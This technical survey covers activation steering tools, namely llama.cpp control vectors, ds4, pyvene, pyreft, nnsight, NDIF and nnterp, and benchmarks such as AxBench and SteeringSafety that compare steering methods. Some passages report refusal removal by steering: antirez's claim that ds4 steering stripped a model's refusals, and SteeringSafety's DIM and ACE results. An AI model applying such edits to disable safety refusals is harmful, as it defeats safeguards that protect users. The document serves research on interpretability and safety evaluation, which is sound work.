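The original change added steering to the code for only one architecture. For all the others, llama.cpp still accepted the command-line option, loaded the file and checked its width, but the model's code never added the vector, so the user got unsteered output and no error message.

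Someone noticed this with Cohere's Command R model. The fix, titled *fixes #7999*, covered Qwen2 and every other architecture llama.cpp supported in mid-2024, and it moved the addition into one shared function. Each architecture's code still had to call that function, and the code for some architectures added later did not. Change 20653, in a build that probably dates from March 2026, added the missing calls for Qwen3.5, Qwen-Next and the remaining models.

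Between mid-2024 and early 2026, whether steering worked in llama.cpp depended on the model and the build. If a vector had no effect at any strength, the engine might never have added it, but a researcher could easily conclude that the vector was bad or that the model was hard to steer. A quick test is to set a very high coefficient, such as 1,000. If the model still writes fluent text, it is almost certainly not being steered.

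### Changing the strength without a restart

llama.cpp's server takes its control vectors and their strengths from the command line when it starts. In December 2024 a user who steers a model for creative writing asked for a way to change them while the server is running, in llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024), issue 10685. The user had built a web page with a slider for each vector, but every movement of a slider meant restarting the server and loading the whole model again. The server could already adjust LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights, through its web interface, and the request proposed the same arrangement for control vectors. The issue was still open in late May 2026, with nobody assigned to it.

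From the start, llama.cpp's C interface has included a function that replaces or clears the current control vector in a loaded model, so a programmer who builds on the library directly can change the steering strength between replies. The server has no way to call that function over the network. Even if it did, all users of the server would share the same steering, because the engine keeps one control vector for everything it processes together.

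### A different file format in ds4

In May 2026 the programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, released ds4, an engine written for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. ecosyste.ms' *antirez/ds4* (2026) dates the repository to 6 May and recorded more than 7,000 stars five days later. Steering was one of the engine's earliest features. The engine loads the model from a GGUF file but does not use that format for control vectors. DS4's *Directional Steering* describes a plain file of 43 × 4,096 numbers, one unit vector for each layer, with no names or fields. The extraction tool also writes a metadata file, but the engine reads only the numbers.

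ds4 also applies the direction differently. For an output $y$ and a direction $d$ of length 1, it computes

$$y' = y - s\,(d \cdot y)\,d$$

where $s$ is the scale. This multiplies the part of $y$ that lies along $d$ by $1 - s$ and leaves the rest alone. A scale of 1 removes that part, −1 doubles it, and 2 reverses it. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the activation is, but here the size and the sign of the push depend on what the model has already computed. If $y$ has no component along $d$, ds4 changes nothing. If $y$ points away from $d$, a scale of −1 pushes it further away. The engine applies the edit to the output of the MLP, the attention part or both, before that output joins the residual stream.

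ds4 files and GGUF control vectors are therefore poor substitutes for one another. A short script could repack the numbers from a ds4 file into GGUF, but llama.cpp would add them as a constant at the end of each layer. The signs also have opposite meanings, because a positive scale in ds4 weakens the direction.

The example that comes with ds4 uses 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information briefly or at length. When asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 67 words at a scale of −1, 136 unsteered and 140 at a scale of 1. When asked what DNS does, it wrote 44 words unsteered and 171 at a scale of 2. Scales of −2 or −3 could make it repeat itself. These figures come from one reply per setting, so they show that the control has an effect but give little evidence of how reliable it is or whether the shorter answers are as accurate.

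Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, wrote about ds4 ten days after its repository appeared. He called the steering "very rudimentary" and pointed out that a user could get the same effect by asking for a short answer. antirez replied that only the example is a toy. He said he had used the same feature to remove the model's refusals entirely, but he did not publish that direction, so nobody else can check the claim with his file. antirez has since let users choose when steering applies, for example only after the model has finished thinking or only outside tool calls, so anyone repeating a ds4 result also needs to know that setting.

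## General intervention frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Steering packages mostly add vectors to activations. Interpretability researchers also overwrite activations with those from another prompt, set single neurons to chosen values, or train small modules that edit the residual stream. An intervention framework supports all these edits through one interface, and steering is among the simplest.

Two research groups wrote most of this software. pyvene and its companion pyreft come mainly from Stanford, and nnsight comes from the baukit group at Northeastern University. nnterp, a smaller library by Clément Dumas, adds common layer names to nnsight. All four work on the original Hugging Face model without converting it as TransformerLens does, so the unsteered model keeps its own weights and code.

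### The same edit in pyvene and nnsight

In pyvene, the user declares an edit in a configuration and then runs the model with it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, include an "addition" edit, which is ordinary steering. The following code, adapted from their examples, adds a vector to the output of layer 15 at every token of a prompt:

```python
import pyvene as pv

steered = pv.IntervenableModel(pv.IntervenableConfig({
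    "layer": 15,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.AdditionIntervention,
}), model=model)

inputs = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
n_tokens = inputs["input_ids"].shape[1]
_, outputs = steered(
    base=inputs,
    unit_locations={"base": list(range(n_tokens))},
    source_representations=alpha * v,
)
```

With nnsight, the user writes the edit as Python code inside a `with` block. This version follows the examples on the library's package page, PyPI's *nnsight*:

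```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf", dispatch=True)

with lm.trace(prompt):
    lm.model.layers[15].output[:] += alpha * v
    logits = lm.output.logits.save()
```

When Python reaches the line that edits layer 15, nnsight defers it. nnsight starts the model, waits until layer 15 has produced its output, and then runs the line on the real tensor. Values are discarded at the end of the block unless the user has called `save` on them.

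Neither the pyvene version nor the nnsight version needs a hook function or a line to remove it. pyvene users also don't have to write the path to the layer. To move the edit from Llama to GPT-2-XL, a pyvene user loads the other model and supplies a new vector, while "block_output" stays the same. An nnsight user also changes `lm.model.layers[15]` to `lm.transformer.h[15]`.

In both versions, the user still has to search for a new layer and coefficient when switching models, because other differences between models remain. For example, layer 15 is about halfway through Llama 2 7B but only a third of the way through GPT-2-XL.

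The two samples also cover only one pass over a prompt. To steer a whole reply in nnsight, the user calls `generate` and puts the edit in a loop over the generation steps. Without the loop, the edit applies only to the first pass, which processes the prompt. pyvene needs no loop. In one of the paper's examples, `generate` adds 0.3 times the embedding of "happy" or "sad" to the MLP output of every layer at each step as a small model writes a story. A separate setting, `intervene_on_prompt`, makes pyvene edit the prompt. Anyone moving a result between the frameworks has to check which tokens each version steers.

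### What a pyvene configuration records

A pyvene configuration is data that a program can save and that pyvene can upload to Hugging Face's public model hub. The configuration in the sample records the layer, the place in the layer and the kind of edit. It is more explicit than a GGUF control vector, which doesn't record the place in the layer and relies on llama.cpp to set it.

However, the sample passes the vector with the call, so saving `steered` would store a description of the edit without the vector. To share a working edit, a user has to put the vector in the configuration, which pyvene allows for constant values. The token positions also come with each call. Anyone who loads the file needs a paper or script to learn which tokens to steer, how to format the prompt, and which exact model to load.

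Wu and colleagues tested pyvene by reproducing an experiment in which Meng and colleagues traced where GPT-2-XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experiment adds noise to the input so that the model no longer produces the correct answer, then restores individual activations to see which ones bring it back. The pyvene version takes about 20 lines of code and reproduces the main figure, which is good evidence that the library can express a complicated experiment briefly. However, the comparison covers only one figure and one model, and the experiment doesn't involve steering.

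The second experiment in the pyvene paper is more relevant to choosing where to steer. It looked for the information that makes Pythia-6.9B, another open model, continue "Sarah walked because" with "she". A simple classifier could read the gender from almost every component tested, with 100% accuracy. The experiment then used pyvene to learn directions that change the pronoun when swapped between two prompts, and these worked in far fewer places. A model can therefore hold information at a layer without using it there, so a layer chosen by a classifier's accuracy may be a poor place to steer.

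*A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, on PyPI, claims that pyvene works on any PyTorch model. The short component names work only for a built-in list of architectures, but for other models the user can give the module's path as a string, as in plain PyTorch. pyvene also supports recurrent networks, which call the same module once per time step. Its hooks count the calls so that an edit can apply at only one step. Wu and colleagues present this as something earlier hook libraries could not do, although a user could add a counter to a handwritten hook.

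PyPI's *recent updates for pyvene* lists 15 releases in 2024 and two in 2025, the last being 0.1.8 on 26 May. That was still the latest version on PyPI in November 2026, although the package page describes pyvene as "under active development". Version 0.1.8 came out about two months before Transformers 4.54, which changed what Llama's layers return. Anyone using pyvene with a newer version of Transformers should first check that an edit reaches every prompt in a batch.

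### Learned edits with pyreft

Some edits come from training instead of contrast pairs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, keep the model's weights fixed and train a small edit to its activations. Their main method, LoReFT, replaces an activation $h$ of width $d$ by

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ and $W$ are matrices with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. The rows of $R$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. $Rh$ measures how far $h$ extends along each of them, and $Wh + b$ computes how far it should extend instead. The edit changes $h$ along these $r$ directions only.

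Two methods from earlier sections are special cases of LoReFT. If $W = R$, the formula reduces to $h' = h + R^{\top}b$, which is ordinary steering because it adds the same vector whatever $h$ is. If $r = 1$, $b = 0$ and $W = (1-s)R$, the formula scales the activation along one direction, as ds4 does. LoReFT is more flexible than either because it learns $W$ separately, so the size and direction of the change can depend on the activation.

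pyreft, which builds on pyvene, trains and shares these edits. Its walkthrough, PyPI's *pyreft by pyvene*, applies a rank-4 edit ($r = 4$) to Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 15. With $d = 4{,}096$, $R$ and $W$ hold 16,384 numbers each and $b$ holds 4, which gives 32,772 trained numbers. A plain steering vector for the same layer has 4,096.

*ReFT* reports in its published abstract that its methods need 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA. The ratio depends on how many places each method edits and at what rank. In the pyreft walkthrough, a rank-4 LoRA adapter on one matrix has 32,768 parameters, almost the same number as the rank-4 ReFT edit.

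In the walkthrough, 36 seconds of training on ten examples teaches the model to answer only in emoji. The model then replied with four emoji when asked which of two dog breeds people find cuter, a question that was not among the examples. The edit can therefore carry over to a new question, but one reply is too few to tell how often it does.

One command then uploads the edit to Hugging Face. To use it, another person loads the base model separately and attaches the downloaded edit. In this example, the edit applies only to the last token of the prompt, so the user's code has to find that token and pass its position to `generate`. The training prompts also used Llama 2's chat markers and a particular system message. Someone who steers every token or uses another template is running a setup the trainer didn't test.

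According to its PyPI description, pyreft supports any pretrained language model on Hugging Face. Its upkeep has been similar to pyvene's. Safety CLI's *Pyreft* lists nine versions, the latest of which, 0.1.0, is dated 4 February 2025. Several of the same researchers later created AxBench, a steering-method benchmark covered in the next section.

### How nnsight runs an edit

nnsight accepts any PyTorch model and has ready-made support for language models from Transformers, for image generators and for the vLLM serving engine. Its main advantage over a declared configuration is that the user can write almost any calculation between reading an activation and changing it.

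*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that sets three neurons inside the layer 16 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". The model then predicts "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines with a PyTorch hook and three with nnsight. Vectors in repeng can't reach inside the MLP, where this edit is made.

In the paper's design, nnsight turns the code in the block into an intervention graph. The graph lists the operations to perform and connects them to the model through getters, which take values out of the model, and setters, which put values back. For steering at layer 15, a getter takes the layer's output, an addition operation adds $\alpha v$, and a setter passes the sum to layer 16.

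The combined computation must not contain a loop. Layer 20's output depends on layer 15's, so an edit can't read layer 20's output and use it to change layer 15 in the same pass. Because of this rule, the current version requires users to write edits in the order the model runs its layers.

The paper's version of nnsight can save a graph as JSON and run it later or on another computer. The file records the operations themselves, unlike the vector formats covered so far, in which the use of the numbers depends on the receiving program. It refers to layers by their names in one architecture, so it isn't portable between models.

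nnsight can also run several prompts in one pass and keep their edits separate. A researcher can put the same prompt in twice, steer one copy and leave the other alone. Because the two runs share their weights, software and settings, any difference between them beyond rounding comes from the edit.

Of the four libraries, nnsight changes fastest. According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), versions 0.5.14 and 0.5.15 came out five days apart in January 2026. By 23 November the project had reached 0.8.4. Users get fixes and support for new models, but old scripts soon go out of date. The example code in the nnsight paper loads a model with `LanguageModel`, while the current examples use `TransformersModel`. An older introduction on ecosyste.ms reads a GPT-2 layer's activations from `output[0]`, and the current one reads them from `output`. A paper that uses nnsight needs to list the exact versions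 of nnsight and Transformers.

### Running edits remotely on NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation helps fund, runs nnsight experiments on models too large for most researchers' own computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, even though better open models were available. They suggest cost and engineering work as reasons. A model with 530 billion parameters, for example, takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

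To use NDIF, the user obtains a key and adds `remote=True` to the call that opens the block:

```python
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    lm.model.layers[15].output[:] += alpha * v
    logits = lm.output.logits.save()
```

nnsight sends the edit to a server where the model is already in memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each part receives the whole edit and works on its own share of the weights. The server returns only the values that the user saved. A researcher who needs one score per prompt can compute it inside the block and avoid downloading thousands of activations.

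Many users share one copy of each model on NDIF, which keeps their edits separate and applies each edit only during its request. The paper contrasts this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. That code could interfere with other people's work, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

NDIF could help with reproducibility, because two people who send the same script can run it on the same weights and software. This works only while NDIF hosts the model and doesn't change the server software in a way that affects the result. The code for the service is public, so a laboratory with enough GPUs can run its own. NDIF can host only models whose weights are available to it, and users need the publisher's permission for models with restricted access. Researchers therefore can't study closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude this way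 unless the owners adopt a similar system.

### nnterp's common names and checks

nnterp removes the remaining path from the nnsight example. Dumas, in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, gives it a ready-made steering call:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

lm = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2-xl")

with lm.trace(prompt):
    lm.steer(layers=15, steering_vector=v, factor=alpha)
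    logits = lm.logits.save()
```

The same code runs on Llama with a different model name and vector. For other edits, `layers_output[15]` gives block 15's output activations in every supported architecture, whether the layer returns a tensor or a tuple.

The tuple matters because of the change in Transformers 4.54. From that version on, Llama and Qwen layers return a tensor instead of a tuple, which *nnterp* says caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The paper doesn't describe them, but a line of older nnsight code shows how one could arise:

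```python
lm.model.layers[15].output[0][:] += alpha * v
```

`output[0]` held the activations for the whole batch when the layer returned a tuple, but it holds only the first prompt's activations when the layer returns a tensor. Code that steers `output[0]` still works for one prompt, so a quick test looks fine. With eight prompts, it steers only the first. If a researcher averages the effect over all eight, the result is roughly an eighth of the true size, and nothing in the output shows why.

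nnterp runs several checks each time it loads a model. It confirms that the outputs have the expected shapes, that edits affect the model's output, and that skipping a layer behaves as it should. If the user has asked for access to the attention probabilities, it also checks that they add up to 1. According to the paper, these checks caught the problem in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. A similar check in llama.cpp would have exposed the architectures that loaded a control vector and then ignored it.

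The checks test whether the names refer to the right parts of the model and whether edits have an effect. They don't compare the numbers with those from an independent implementation. They also can't detect whether the user chose the right place to intervene, so a vector taken from block 14 and added after block 15 would pass them all. Dumas describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain.

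Shared names can also hide differences between architectures. In Llama, a vector added to the MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output first, which changes the vector's length and makes its effect depend on the rest of the output. The nnterp name `mlps_output[15]` is the same for both models, so the same edit there can have quite different strengths. Steering at `layers_output[15]` avoids this problem.

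nnterp covers 16 model families according to the paper's abstract, but 21 according to a later section. An appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, including mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, for which repeng can't train vectors. If nnterp doesn't recognise an architecture, users can supply the names of its parts and run the test suite on it. According to the documentation, a model that loads without an error probably works, even if nobody has officially tested it.

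nnterp has no vector format of its own, so people share scripts and store their vectors however they like. Its repository has moved to the NDIF team's account, where *nnterp* recorded a change on 12 January 2026, 11 open issues and 72 stars. That is a small user base for a library that has to keep up with both nnsight and Transformers.

### When a plain hook is enough

Some experiments need a framework, such as a pyvene example that runs three prompts in sequence. It inserts the activation for "language" in "The language of Spain is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is", then inserts the activation from the end of that altered run into a run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" is then among the model's five most likely next words, as if the model had combined the language of the first prompt with the country of the second. A user could write this with hooks, but would have to keep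 track of which activation belongs to which run. repeng and the Steering Vectors library cannot express it.

Someone who only wants to add one vector gains much less from these frameworks. The hook at the start of this report takes under ten lines, and the user can put a print statement or a breakpoint inside it. If it fails, the error message usually points to one of those lines. In nnsight, the library controls how the code in the block runs, so debugging can involve the library's internals. In pyvene, specifying a single token position can require an expression such as `{"sources->base": (None, [[[position]]])}`, and one missing bracket breaks it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that support for complicated edits makes pyvene less efficient.

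A plain hook also has fewer dependencies that can break, since it relies on PyTorch and the model code in Transformers, while an nnterp script also needs compatible versions of nnterp and nnsight. But people who write plain hooks have to notice changes like the one in Transformers 4.54 themselves. They can catch most such errors with two quick tests, first checking that steering a batch of several prompts changes every output, then that removing the hook returns every output to its baseline.

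## Toolkits and benchmarks that compare steering methods, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2024, researchers could write most steering methods in a few lines of pyvene or nnsight, but they had little basis for choosing one method over another. ActAdd's first results came from GPT-2-XL and CAA's from Llama 2 Chat, and the two papers measured different behaviours in different ways. Starting in January 2025, several teams each put many methods into one codebase and tested them with the same models, data and metrics.

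### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of getting a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers. They tested the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2, steering at layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. They used pyvene for all the activation edits.

The 500 concepts came from the labels of GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma. An SAE is a separately trained network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, which can be used as a steering vector without contrast pairs.

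For each concept, the methods that need training data drew on the same 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. In the test, the model answered ten general instructions per concept. GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for relating to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

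An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so an answer that follows the instruction perfectly but ignores the concept gets 0. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team tried 14 settings for every concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

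The table gives averages over both models and all layers for nine of the methods. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each method detects the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes a prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trained edits to activations | 0.741 | – |
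| LoRA | A small set of extra trained weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Mean activation with the concept minus mean without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | Direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| PCA | Main direction of variation among examples with the concept | 0.105 | 0.652 |
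| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | One vector, trained to make answers with the concept more likely | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting performed best, and the simple mean difference beat SAEs, which require far more compute. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, came close to prompting on the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698 at layer 10) but not on the larger one, where prompting improved and ReFT-r1 did not (0.630 against 1.075 at layer 20). The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but hardly steered the model at all, which agrees with pyvene's finding that a classifier's accuracy poorly predicts where an edit will work.

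This ranking would have been hard to assemble from separate papers, because the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. On the larger model, the mean difference scored higher than SAEs at both layer 20 (0.322 against 0.191) and layer 31 (0.158 against 0.140). But if one paper had tested only SAEs at layer 20 and another only the mean difference at layer 31, a reader comparing them would have concluded that SAEs were better.

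The SAEs had some disadvantages. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base model, although they steered the chat model. They also acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract features. The training mismatch can't explain the whole result, since SAEs also lost on the larger model, but the labels might explain more of it.

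The test also suits prompting because it rewards mentioning a concept that a user can easily name. It therefore doesn't show how prompting and steering compare on behaviours that a model won't adopt on request.

Anyone who reruns AxBench should compare their results with the paper's tables, because some figures in its text differ. In the text, ReFT-r1 and the mean difference beat SAEs on 88.0% and 61.6% of concepts, respectively, but the table gives 81.8% and 58.7%. The methods rank in the same order in both.

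### A wider count of side effects

Newer methods have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports this for A-PSR, which learns a steering direction at every layer from the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength for each token. AxBench checks for only two kinds of damage, answers that drift from the instruction and answers that read badly. To measure other side effects of steering, the paper adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness, and refusal of harmful and harmless requests.

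The study covers 23 methods: 19 that edit activations, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. As a control, it also computes mean differences after shuffling the labels, which should give a vector with no particular meaning. It reuses AxBench's two Gemma models, judge, scoring prompts and data-generation templates, and tests the same kind of concepts.

The study averages the damage across eleven side-effect measures, each expressed as a fraction of its scale, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, out of a possible 2, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12. No method that edits activations achieved a higher concept score than prompting without also doing more damage.

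That conclusion could depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so the team repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When a few measures carried most of the weight, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that suits them better than prompting.

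On 50 text concepts with the smaller model, however, A-PSR raised the concept score more than prompting did, by 1.31 points compared with 0.96. It also lowered relevance to the instruction more, by 0.48 points compared with 0.11. A user who wants a very strong effect may accept the larger drop in relevance.

Yang and colleagues also gave the steered model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of the improvement in overall score it had shown in English, A-PSR kept 92% and the mean difference kept 46%. The mean difference still produced the concept about as often as in English, so a test that checked only for the concept would not have detected that the damage to relevance more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61.

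### SteeringSafety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) studied whether steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. They rebuilt five steering methods from shared components that find a direction, choose the settings and apply the edit, then ran the methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Two of the methods, DIM and ACE, start from a mean difference. DIM removes the activation's component along that direction at every layer, as ds4 does at a scale of 1. ACE replaces this component with its average over the negative examples. The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector. LAT, from the Representation Engineering paper, takes a principal component of differences between activations.

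The team steered towards five goals: making the model comply with harmful requests, reducing two kinds of hallucination, and reducing two kinds of bias. They then scored the model on 18 datasets. With $y_d$ for the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ for the score after it, they computed

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{target}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{others}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

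where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of datasets in the two groups. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 on the target closes half the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If one of four other datasets moves by 0.1 and the rest stay put, entanglement is 0.05. Because of the square, an accidental improvement counts the same as accidental harm.

DIM and ACE were more than 50% effective at removing refusal on Llama and Qwen, while no method reached 20% on bias. Side effects varied widely. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on simple moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 28% to the left and another's 25% to the right. Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2%.

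Steering only when the prompt matched a condition, as in IBM's 2024 method, kept the full effect on refusal with about as little entanglement as the cautious default settings. It worked less well for bias because harmless prompts also matched the condition.

The social-behaviour figures are the least certain. GPT-4o assigned them, and its scores match human judgements less closely than those of the judges used for refusal and factual answers. The steered model also wrote only 64 tokens per answer. All five methods edit activations, so the study doesn't show whether a prompt would have caused fewer side effects.

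### AI Steerability 360, EasyEdit2 and Dialz

A toolkit lets users compare steering methods on their own tasks, whereas a benchmark reports scores for methods that its developers chose and set up. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) present IBM's toolkit in *AI Steerability 360*. It covers more than activation steering, and sorts methods by the part of the process they change, which it calls a control surface. Input controls rewrite the prompt, structural controls change the weights, state controls edit activations or attention while the model runs, and output controls change how the model picks tokens.

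The user puts one or more controls into a steering pipeline, which then works much like an ordinary Hugging Face model. This example, shortened from the paper, steers Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy with CAA:

```python
caa = CAA(data=train_pairs, multiplier=-10.0,
          layer_id=15, token_scope="all")

pipeline = SteeringPipeline(
    model_name_or_path="meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf",
    controls=[caa],
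)
pipeline.steer()
pipeline.generate(**inputs)
```

Calling `steer` computes the vector and attaches the hook. A pipeline with a different control uses the same two calls, so the user can compare steering with fine-tuning or prompting without rewriting the test.

A `UseCase` class holds the test data and metrics, and a `Benchmark` class compares several pipelines by running them on that use case. The benchmark can also try a range of settings for one control and repeat each run to average out random variation.

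The paper's worked comparison tests PASTA, a state control that increases the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt. It uses PASTA to emphasise the instructions given to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 500 words without commas. The paper tries six strengths from 5 to 30 and measures both how well the model followed the instructions and how highly a separate reward model scored the answers. The best strengths were about 10 to 15. Above that, answer quality fell further, and so did instruction-following, which PASTA is meant to improve. The results show why testing a range of strengths is more useful than testing one, but they compare PASTA only with an unsteered model and don't rank rival methods.

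The toolkit splits activation steering into four parts: an estimator that computes the vector, a selector that picks the layer, a transform that edits the activation, and a gate that controls whether steering is applied. ActAdd and CAA use the same transform and gate but different estimators. A developer can therefore change the estimator and keep the other parts, so any difference in the results comes from the estimator.

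*EasyEdit2* (2025) presents another toolkit, which has separate components for generating and applying vectors. Its sample script computes a CAA vector from contrast pairs and uses it to switch a model's replies from English to Chinese. The developers publish the settings files for their experiments and a web demo where users can steer with SAE features. All the steering methods tested in the paper beat its baseline. The results of automatically written prompts varied with prompt quality, whereas in AxBench such prompts ranked first.

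Dialz, which Siddique and colleagues released in 2025, has a narrower scope than IBM's toolkit. Miehling and colleagues list Dialz as a tool for state control, alongside baukit, pyvene and EasySteer, a project for steering inside vLLM.

### One name for several methods

Once methods share a codebase, differences in test data and scoring no longer affect the comparison. But someone has to rewrite each method to fit the codebase, and the new version may not match the original. CAA shows how far versions can drift apart:

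| | Original paper | SteeringSafety | AI Steerability 360 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Raw mean difference | Mean difference rescaled to length 1 | Mean difference, with optional rescaling |
| Coefficient | 1 and −1 when choosing the layer | Whole numbers from −3 to 3 | −10 |
| Tokens steered | All after the user's prompt | "Post-instruction" tokens | "All" |

The difference in the last row may matter most. The original CAA steers every token of the reply, while Siu and colleagues steer only the post-instruction tokens, which they suggest could weaken the effect in long replies. If that is why CAA scored poorly in their study, the score reflects a weakness in their version rather than in CAA as published.

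PCA also refers to several methods. repeng applies PCA to the differences within contrast pairs. AxBench applies it only to examples that contain the concept, so it captures how those examples differ from one another. SteeringSafety applies it to a pool of examples with and without the behaviour. AxBench's low score for PCA is therefore weak evidence about repeng's version.

Some of these departures are unavoidable. Siu and colleagues say they had to make some choices themselves, such as where to apply LAT, because some of the original papers or codebases left out details. They apply LAT at several layers at once, from a quarter of the way through the model up to the chosen layer, while AxBench applies it at a single layer.

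The supervised steering vector had very different results in two similar benchmarks. In AxBench, it scored 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, the worst result in the comparison. Yang and colleagues later tested it with the same model, layer, judge and scoring formula, and it worked moderately well, improving the overall score by at least 0.1. AxBench describes training the vector to make answers with the concept more likely, while the later study describes training it on examples with and without the concept. The later study also used training data written by a different model and tested only 50 text concepts. Any of these differences could be responsible, and the published results don't show which, so AxBench's score alone is not enough reason to dismiss the method.

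### Unequal tuning

A fair comparison also requires testing each method over a suitable range of settings. In SteeringSafety, the methods that add a vector use a direction of length 1 and a coefficient of at most 3, so they can move an activation by at most 3 at each layer. That is a large change in a model whose residual stream activations have small norms, but a tiny one in a model whose activations have large norms. DIM has no such limit because it removes the whole component along its direction, however large.

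The refusal results suggest that this limit matters. By default, the team rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. Even without this filter, CAA, PCA and LAT succeeded on less than 5% of the validation prompts in seven of the nine combinations of method and model. In six of those seven, the search had picked a coefficient of 3 or −3, the largest size allowed. DIM succeeded on 72% to 80%. A wider search would show whether the other methods needed larger coefficients or had found poor directions.

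AxBench reduces this problem by scaling the steering strength to the activations that each concept produces in the model. It still treats methods unequally, since it selects from 14 strengths for most steering methods but gives prompting a single attempt. The same is true of the comparison by Yang and colleagues. But this inequality favours steering, so it can't explain why prompting did so well.

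Their choice of layer could hurt some steering methods. They apply every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models because three of the newer methods were designed for that layer. In the smaller model, layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through. AxBench had already found that the mean difference scored 0.297 at layer 10 of this model and 0.178 at layer 20, and that ReFT-r1 also did better at layer 10. A-PSR avoids the problem because it steers at every layer.

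### Checking a new version against the original

The direct way to test a reimplemented method is to repeat an experiment from the original paper and compare the results. None of the three benchmark papers reports such a check among its main results. Siu and colleagues reimplemented all five of their methods. Yang and colleagues reused a trained network for one method and followed AxBench's evaluation code, but they don't specify in their list of settings which methods run on the original authors' code. Miehling and colleagues model their CAA example on the original sycophancy experiment, but they show a reply before and after steering rather than a comparison with the published scores.

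The benchmark teams checked their judges more carefully. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another. For SteeringSafety, the team compared 100 automatic verdicts with human ones on each of two datasets and found agreement of 93% and 96%. These checks support the judges' scores, but they don't test whether the code labeled CAA implements the method in the CAA paper.

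A toolkit's developers could check their implementation of CAA by repeating the original test of corrigible answers on Llama 2 Chat and comparing their probabilities with the published ones. This would take little work, since the original code is public and a vector takes only minutes to compute.

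## Steering inside serving engines, 2025 to 2026

The toolkits and benchmarks in the previous section mostly run models through Transformers, which suits small experiments. A serving engine is a better fit for a researcher with many thousands of test prompts, or a company that wants to steer a model for all its users. Since September 2025, three groups have released tools for steering in vLLM: EasySteer from Zhejiang University, vLLM-Lens from the UK AI Security Institute, and vLLM Hook from IBM. nnsight can also run its edits on vLLM instead of Transformers. All four have to handle situations that don't arise with an ordinary hook in Transformers.

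### Why a Transformers hook can fail in vLLM

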